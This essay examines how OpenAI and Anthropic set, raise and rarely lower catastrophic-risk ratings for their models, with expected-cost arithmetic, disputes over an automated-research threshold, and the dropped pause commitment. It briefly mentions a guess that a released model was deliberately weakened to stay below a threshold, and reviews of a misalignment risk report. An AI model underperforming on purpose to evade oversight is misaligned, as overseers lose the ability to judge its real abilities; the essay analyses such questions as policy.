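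The next step took six months. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model, Astra, was Critical. This was a precaution, but within a month, by early September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI isn't known to have rated any model Critical in biology.

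### When a precaution is worth its cost

A precautionary rating can be sensible even if the company thinks the danger is probably not there. Suppose that a missed danger costs 20 times as much as a needless safeguard, and that the danger is real with probability p. Adding the safeguard has an expected cost of 1 × (1−p), because it is wasted only if there is no danger. Leaving it out has an expected cost of 20 × p. The safeguard is therefore worth adding when

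20p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/21, or about 5%.

Needless safeguards have drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, including work that has nothing to do with cybersecurity. Anthropic's filters on Fable block most biology research.

A company that follows this rule can issue ratings that only go up even if its beliefs are unbiased. Suppose it tracks five dangers and estimates the risk of each at 4%, just too low to act on. It plans to test each one. It expects a 20% chance of an alarming result, which would raise its estimate to 12%, and an 80% chance of a reassuring result, which would lower it to 2%. Conservation of expected evidence holds, because 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. On average, one of the five tests is alarming, and the company issues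 a higher rating. The other four estimates fall by half, but those ratings don't change because there was no higher rating to remove. An outsider would count one increase and no decreases.

The higher rating is also hard to reverse. If a company's rule is to keep a safeguard until its risk estimate falls below 5%, it would still keep the safeguard after later tests cut the estimate from 12% to 6%. Below 5%, however, the company should drop it. If strong evidence of safety accumulated for years and no rating ever came down, the potential harm from missing a danger would no longer justify keeping the ratings high.

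### Apparent reductions

Neither company is known to have lowered its risk estimate for a given model and danger, though some of their decisions look like reductions.

The best-known example is OpenAI's rating for persuasion, which measured how well its models could change people's minds. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o Medium. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks, and planned to deal with the problem through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The new framework was meant for dangers that could kill thousands of people or do comparable economic damage, so the removal may mean that OpenAI thought persuasion fell short of that. But OpenAI changed its policy on which dangers to rate without claiming that its models had become less persuasive or that its earlier ratings were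 too high.

Anthropic's apparent reduction from "low" to "very low" in June 2026 was a correction to a summary. Anthropic (2026) had described the alignment risk of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as "low" in the summary of their system card and "very low" in the body, and it corrected the summary two weeks later. In the card for Opus 4.8, published in May, Anthropic (2026) wrote that catastrophic risks "remain low given our current mitigations", but this can't be compared with the "very low" in June because it covered weapons and automated research as well as misalignment.

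A developer can also make a safeguard less restrictive without lowering its estimate of the risk. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic maintains that the new filters are just as robust. If that is right, the filters have become better at recognising harmless requests, and the change is not evidence of how dangerous Anthropic thinks harmful requests are.

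The CB-2 threshold also changed. According to the Russian report, it used to cover models that significantly help attackers and now covers only those that can functionally replace scarce human expertise. Models could become more dangerous without meeting the new definition, so an unchanged rating of "not crossed" could hide an increase in risk.

### The suspicion that ratings are too low

That possibility leads to the opposite complaint, that companies understate danger because a high rating can delay a product or make it less useful. They could do so even with honest beliefs. Suppose only a quarter of the harm from a missed danger would fall on the company. It would then count that harm as 5 instead of 20, against 1 for a needless safeguard, and would add the safeguard only if the probability of danger were above 1/6, or about 17%. At 12%, it would leave out a safeguard that the public would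 want.

The sharpest recent dispute is about automated AI research. One of Anthropic's thresholds is for AI that doubles the pace of the company's own progress, and Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi calls the supporting argument "rather motivated grasping at straws". The estimated speed-up was 1.88 times, and 32 of 100 refits of the data gave 2 or more. If that share is roughly the probability that Mythos 5.2 crossed the threshold, it is well above both 5% and 17%. But human researchers may have produced some of the speed-up. Anthropic explained an earlier acceleration that way, according to hugobowne's *Overview*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card.

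The day after it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated the filing for its planned share sale to say it had met the threshold after all. It based this on the progress it expects from future models, which its policy counts, not on what current models had done. thezvi finds it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened the released model to stay below the threshold, because METR had tested an earlier version that was better at AI research. This is a guess, and a company trying to hide the speed-up would be unlikely to disclose it to investors a day later.

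thezvi also worries about how Anthropic updates its arguments. Each new card considers only what has changed since the last one, so the company can write off every small change and keep a conclusion that it should have given up. Suppose a company calls a risk "very low" up to 1%, and the risk starts at 0.4%. If each of five releases raises it by a quarter, it goes to 0.5%, 0.63%, 0.78%, 0.98% and then 1.22%. None of these steps is dramatic, but the risk has tripled. With weapons, thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but asks what test score would have been high enough. No plan that experts produced with the model's help scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. On the other hand, graders thought that reproducing the plans without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

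A similar doubt applies to persuasion, which Anthropic still tests. A version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safeguards scored within the range for one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but when Anthropic was uncertain about biology, it applied the higher rating.

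Outside reviewers have so far had limited power to check developers' risk ratings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review for METR as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises the review as questioning the method while agreeing that the risk is low. Anthropic also published a critique generated by Mythos 5, which had access to internal documents. According to the critique, the report was mostly candid, but one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic's decision to publish this criticism suggests that it was not set on hiding bad news.

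A high rating may also restrict a developer less than the complaint assumes. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out a Critical rating, though it at first limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities to testers it had chosen. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company isn't slowing development more broadly.

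### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

A developer can loosen its commitments without changing its risk estimate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling catastrophic risks, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, until a February 2026 rewrite removed that commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that this broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions, and calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

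Anthropic had not become less worried. In the same month, it rated the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", almost word for word what Bowman and colleagues had written in October. Someone who inferred the company's beliefs from its promises would have thought it was becoming less worried, but six months later it raised the rating.

Competition is one possible explanation. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do, and its risk reports distinguish the total danger from the part that its own models add. Suppose that the danger, if real, would do 20 units of harm, and that a needless pause would do 1. If a pause by Anthropic prevented all 20 units, it would be worthwhile whenever the probability of the danger was above 1/21 (about 5%). If rivals would cause 15 of those units anyway, a pause would prevent only 5, and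 the threshold would rise to 1/6 (about 17%). A company that puts the probability at 10% could therefore promise to pause when it expects others to follow, and withdraw the promise when it doesn't, without changing its estimate. A company that only wanted to keep selling could justify withdrawing the promise in the same way.

Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, listed the rewrite and the company's heavy spending on speeding up AI research among the actions he finds hard to reconcile with its warnings. Dario Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying Mythos and filtering biology requests aggressively. thezvi accepts that these were costly, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. Amodei acknowledged that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each one.
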